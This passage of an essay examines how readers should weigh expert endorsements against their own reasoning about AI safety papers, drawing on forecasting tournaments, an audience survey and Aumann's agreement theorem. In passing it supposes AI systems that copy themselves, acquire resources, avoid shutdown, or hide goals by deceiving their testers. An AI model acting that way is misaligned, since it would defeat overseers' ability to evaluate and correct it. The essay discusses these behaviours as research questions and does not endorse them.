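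Alexander still trusted his own reasoning on most subjects, except for notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knew little about. He was also glad that some people take strange arguments seriously, since otherwise nobody would discover the ones that are right. An outside mathematician has good reason to trust their own judgement of a proof, because false proofs seldom convince them for long, but they have no such record with arguments about what superintelligent AI would want.

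### What does the expert add?

Most readers of a safety paper are somewhere between Yudkowsky's ideal reader, who understands the whole argument, and the young Alexander. Suppose again that a reader starts at 20% (odds of 1 to 4) and that an expert's endorsement alone would raise this to 50%. Reading the paper alone would multiply the odds by 1.75, raising the probability to about 30%. What should the reader believe after both reading the paper and learning of the endorsement?

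It depends on what the expert knows that the reader doesn't:

| What the expert's opinion rests on | Probability with both |
|---|---|
| Only the argument, which the reader has fully assessed | 30% |
| Everything the reader noticed, and more | 50% |
| Considerations independent of the reader's | 64% |

The 30% is Yudkowsky's case. The expert usually endorses stronger arguments than this one, but the reader can see exactly how strong this one is, so the endorsement adds nothing.

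The 64% comes from multiplying the two factors, which gives odds of 7 to 4. Multiplying them is right if the reader's impression and the expert's are independent once we know whether the paper is significant. They would be roughly independent if the reader had judged only the mathematics and the expert only the model's fit.

In the 50% case, the expert has already taken the reader's evidence into account, so only 4/1.75, or about 2.3, of the expert's factor of 4 is new. Here the expert's opinion screens off the reader's. When Yudkowsky published his argument, one commenter complained that rearranging its words would show equally well that authority screens off evidence. The commenter is right in this case. If a well-informed expert has considered everything the reader noticed, the reader should adopt the expert's view, though this may be hard to accept after spending a weekend on the paper.

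The reader has to talk to the expert about the paper's content to find out which row applies, because an endorsement alone could fit any of them.

### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* summarises the most thorough test so far of whether argument brings people closer to agreement about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to make better predictions, ran the test in April and May 2023, asking 22 people who disagreed strongly to work out why. The 11 sceptics were two specialists and nine superforecasters, who have outstanding records in forecasting contests. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject. All 22 estimated the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse that lasts at least a million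 years.

The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the full report, describe an online forum and fortnightly video calls between members of opposite groups, in which each had to summarise the other's views. The estimates hardly moved:

| | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after |
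|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

At the start, it would have taken evidence with a likelihood ratio of 333 to bring the median sceptic to the median concerned view, and by the end, 208. Argument may not have caused even this much convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to respond to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Only one mentioned learning a relevant fact, about how often other species died out after humans arrived.

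Misunderstanding doesn't explain the result, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Nor did they disagree about whether powerful AI was coming. Both groups' medians gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically relevant areas by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues traced the dispute to other questions:

- When will AI be far more capable than people at everything that matters? The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450.
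- How often will AI systems develop goals that could lead to human extinction?
- Will it remain difficult, even for an advanced AI, to kill everyone?
- How well will society respond to the danger?

Different starting points lay behind the two groups' disagreement. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group from the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. The concerned group was also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics tended to distrust as a way of forecasting. A reader with the sceptics' attitude would discount almost any theoretical safety paper before reading it.

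The participants and organisers also came up with about 250 possible cruxes, questions whose answers by 2030 would most change the participants' estimates. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The organisers calculated that the answer would narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5 on average, or by about 5%. Another very informative question for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds, so even after eight weeks of arguing, they expected to learn a lot from endorsements.

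The project's participants argued about AI risk in general, not about a paper. Their arguments contained nothing like a proof that one side could check, and the organisers chose people because they disagreed. A mathematician who has no settled opinion might be easier to persuade. The project also had no comparison group that heard only trusted experts' verdicts, so it shows that argument did badly, but not that endorsement would have done better.

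### Who changes their mind?

An earlier and larger tournament, held in 2022, had the same result. Specialists and superforecasters discussed several threats to humanity for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, but neither side changed the other's views much (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*). Karger and colleagues say this would be puzzling if the participants were careful Bayesians. It is less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, especially when nobody will find out for decades whether they were right.

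People do sometimes change their minds when the question is narrower. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a 2025 survey, asked scholars who had worked on a joint study with an opponent whether either of them had changed their mind. In about 34% of the answers, scholars reported a change of belief. In 24% they reported none, and in 41% they said it was complicated. One scholar said the studies had shown when their collaborator's intuition holds and when their own does. This kind of agreement is useful for a safety paper, since a model may fit some AI systems and not others.

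Argument also works better when it addresses a person's own reasons. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (2025) follows up experiments in which a personalised, evidence-based conversation with an AI substantially and durably lowered people's belief in conspiracy theories. The effect also held when people thought they were talking to a human. But good evidence against most conspiracy theories is plentiful and easy to find, whereas nobody has comparable evidence about whether a theorem will help make a future AI safe.

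A study from March 2026 is more troubling for anyone who hopes to persuade newcomers. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience at a Harvard event, where Nate Soares spoke for 13 minutes about why advanced AI could cause human extinction. Greg Kestin, a physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. The survey asked for the probability of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. These are the changes among people who answered both before and after, grouped by how much they said they already knew:

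| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Before the event, people's estimates had no significant relation to how familiar they were with the subject. After an hour of argument, those who knew less tended to give higher estimates (a correlation of −0.25).

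Kestin and Soares found that people who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident, and they take this as a sign that the audience was updating its beliefs. But feeling convinced can mislead, as Alexander found when books that contradicted each other convinced him in turn. The newcomers may have been right to move furthest because they were learning something the experts already knew, or they may have been unable to see what was missing from the argument. The survey can't show which. Only two of the ten self-described experts moved at all, and everyone in the audience had chosen to attend a talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

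People's forecasting records give only limited help in deciding which side to believe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* looks at the 38 questions from the 2022 tournament that now have answers. Both groups underestimated AI progress, but the superforecasters did so by more. On average, they gave a 9.7% probability to the results that AI systems achieved on four mathematics and language tests, while the specialists gave 24.6%. This counts somewhat in the specialists' favor on AI. But across all the questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and people's accuracy was almost uncorrelated with how likely they thought a catastrophe was.

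### Agreement without argument

A theorem by Robert Aumann appears to rule out this stubbornness. Suppose two people start with the same prior probabilities, see different evidence, update by Bayes' rule, and end up giving a claim H the probabilities p and q. If these numbers are common knowledge, meaning that both people know them, both know that the other knows them, and so on, then p = q. For the proof, let M be the smallest set of possible worlds that is common knowledge between them. We can split M into pieces according to what the first person might have seen. On every piece, this person gives H the probability p, so the average over M, P(H | M), is also p. Splitting M according to what the second person might have seen gives P(H | M) = q.

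Real disputes about safety papers don't meet these conditions. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, a paper about groups in which any one member can act alone, questions whether people have identical priors and whether they can easily make their honest probabilities common knowledge. The forecasters who reasoned from slow historical change had different priors from those who reasoned from extinct mammals. Aumann's agents also know every logical consequence of what they believe, so they would never need to wait for a proof.

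Even where the theorem applies, people can agree and still know less than they could. Suppose a mathematician sees the result of one fair coin toss and an engineer sees the result of another. Each gives a probability of ½ to the claim that the coins match. If they share only these probabilities, they will agree without learning whether the claim is true. If they also share which side they saw, they will know. A question about model fit can be similar. The mathematician knows which assumption the proof needs, and the engineer knows what training does to networks, but neither fact is much use until someone combines them, which can't happen if the two exchange only endorsements.

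### Arguing first, then asking

This suggests combining argument and endorsement. People who disagree can argue until they find the claim that divides them, then ask an expert about that claim alone. Yudkowsky and Sinick got as far as stating such a claim at the end of their 2013 exchange.

Suppose an enthusiast thinks there is a 60% chance that Cohen and Hutter's paper on the pessimistic agent is significant, and a sceptic thinks there is a 20% chance. They go through the assumptions and find that they disagree only about whether developers could train a network that keeps two models of the world when both fit all the data. Both think the paper has a 70% chance of being significant if developers could do this, and a 10% chance if they couldn't. The enthusiast therefore thinks there is an 83% chance that developers could do it, and the sceptic thinks there is a 17% chance.

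In general, let a be the probability that they would both give the paper after a yes, and b the probability after a no. If they give a yes the probabilities c₁ and c₂, their probabilities for the paper differ by

p₁ − p₂ = (c₁ − c₂)(a − b).

Now they ask someone who trains networks, who says no. Suppose the answer is reliable enough to divide the odds of a yes by 10. The enthusiast's probability that the paper is significant falls to 30% and the sceptic's to 11%, so the gap shrinks from 40 points to 19. If they had asked the same expert whether the paper was significant, a no might have only halved the odds that it was, because experts are less reliable about such a broad question. They would be at 43% and 11%, 32 points apart. The narrower question helps only because the expert can answer it more reliably.

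The equation also shows why the forecasters found no better crux. Since a − b can't exceed 1, a single question can explain a gap of 25 points only if the two sides differ by at least 25 points on its answer. In the 2022 tournament, specialists and superforecasters often agreed about what AI would do in the next few years, so no question about those years could account for much of their disagreement.

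Disputes about papers may be easier to break into parts, because a theorem has a short list of assumptions. But two readers who agree about those may find that their real disagreement is about how dangerous AI is, which is the problem the forecasters had. The forecasters' cruxes also differed by side, with the concerned group's tending to be about alignment research and the sceptics' about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. An expert's answer to one side's question would often not have changed the other side's mind.

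An answer can even push people further apart. Rosenberg and colleagues call a question with this expected effect a divergent crux. For example, if a network passes a test for hidden goals, an optimist may be reassured, while a pessimist decides that it has learned to deceive its testers. The two people then don't have the same a and b, and the equation no longer holds. They can easily find this out by each writing down, before they ask, what they would believe after either answer. They should also agree on the expert beforehand, or whoever dislikes the answer will be tempted to look for another expert.

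Sometimes no expert knows the answer, as with ARC's question of whether a short explanation can capture what training does to a network. An expert can then at most say what experiment would help. The sceptic and the enthusiast may also have chosen the wrong question. If they ask only about one assumption, they may never hear that the assumption doesn't matter because a different design avoids the problem. They should therefore show the expert how they arrived at the question and ask whether it is the right one.

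It may also take many hours of argument to find the point of disagreement, so a reader who only wants to know whether to spend a weekend on a paper would do better to ask someone they trust. Arguing first makes more sense when the decision is large, such as whether to spend a year on a research programme.

Nobody seems to have tested this procedure on safety papers, though it wouldn't be hard to do. An organiser could give 90 mathematicians the same paper and assign them at random to three groups. One group would get an expert's verdict, another would argue in pairs, and the third would argue in pairs and then ask the expert a single question. Their ratings of the paper would show which method produced the most agreement, but it would take years to learn whether they had agreed on the right answer.
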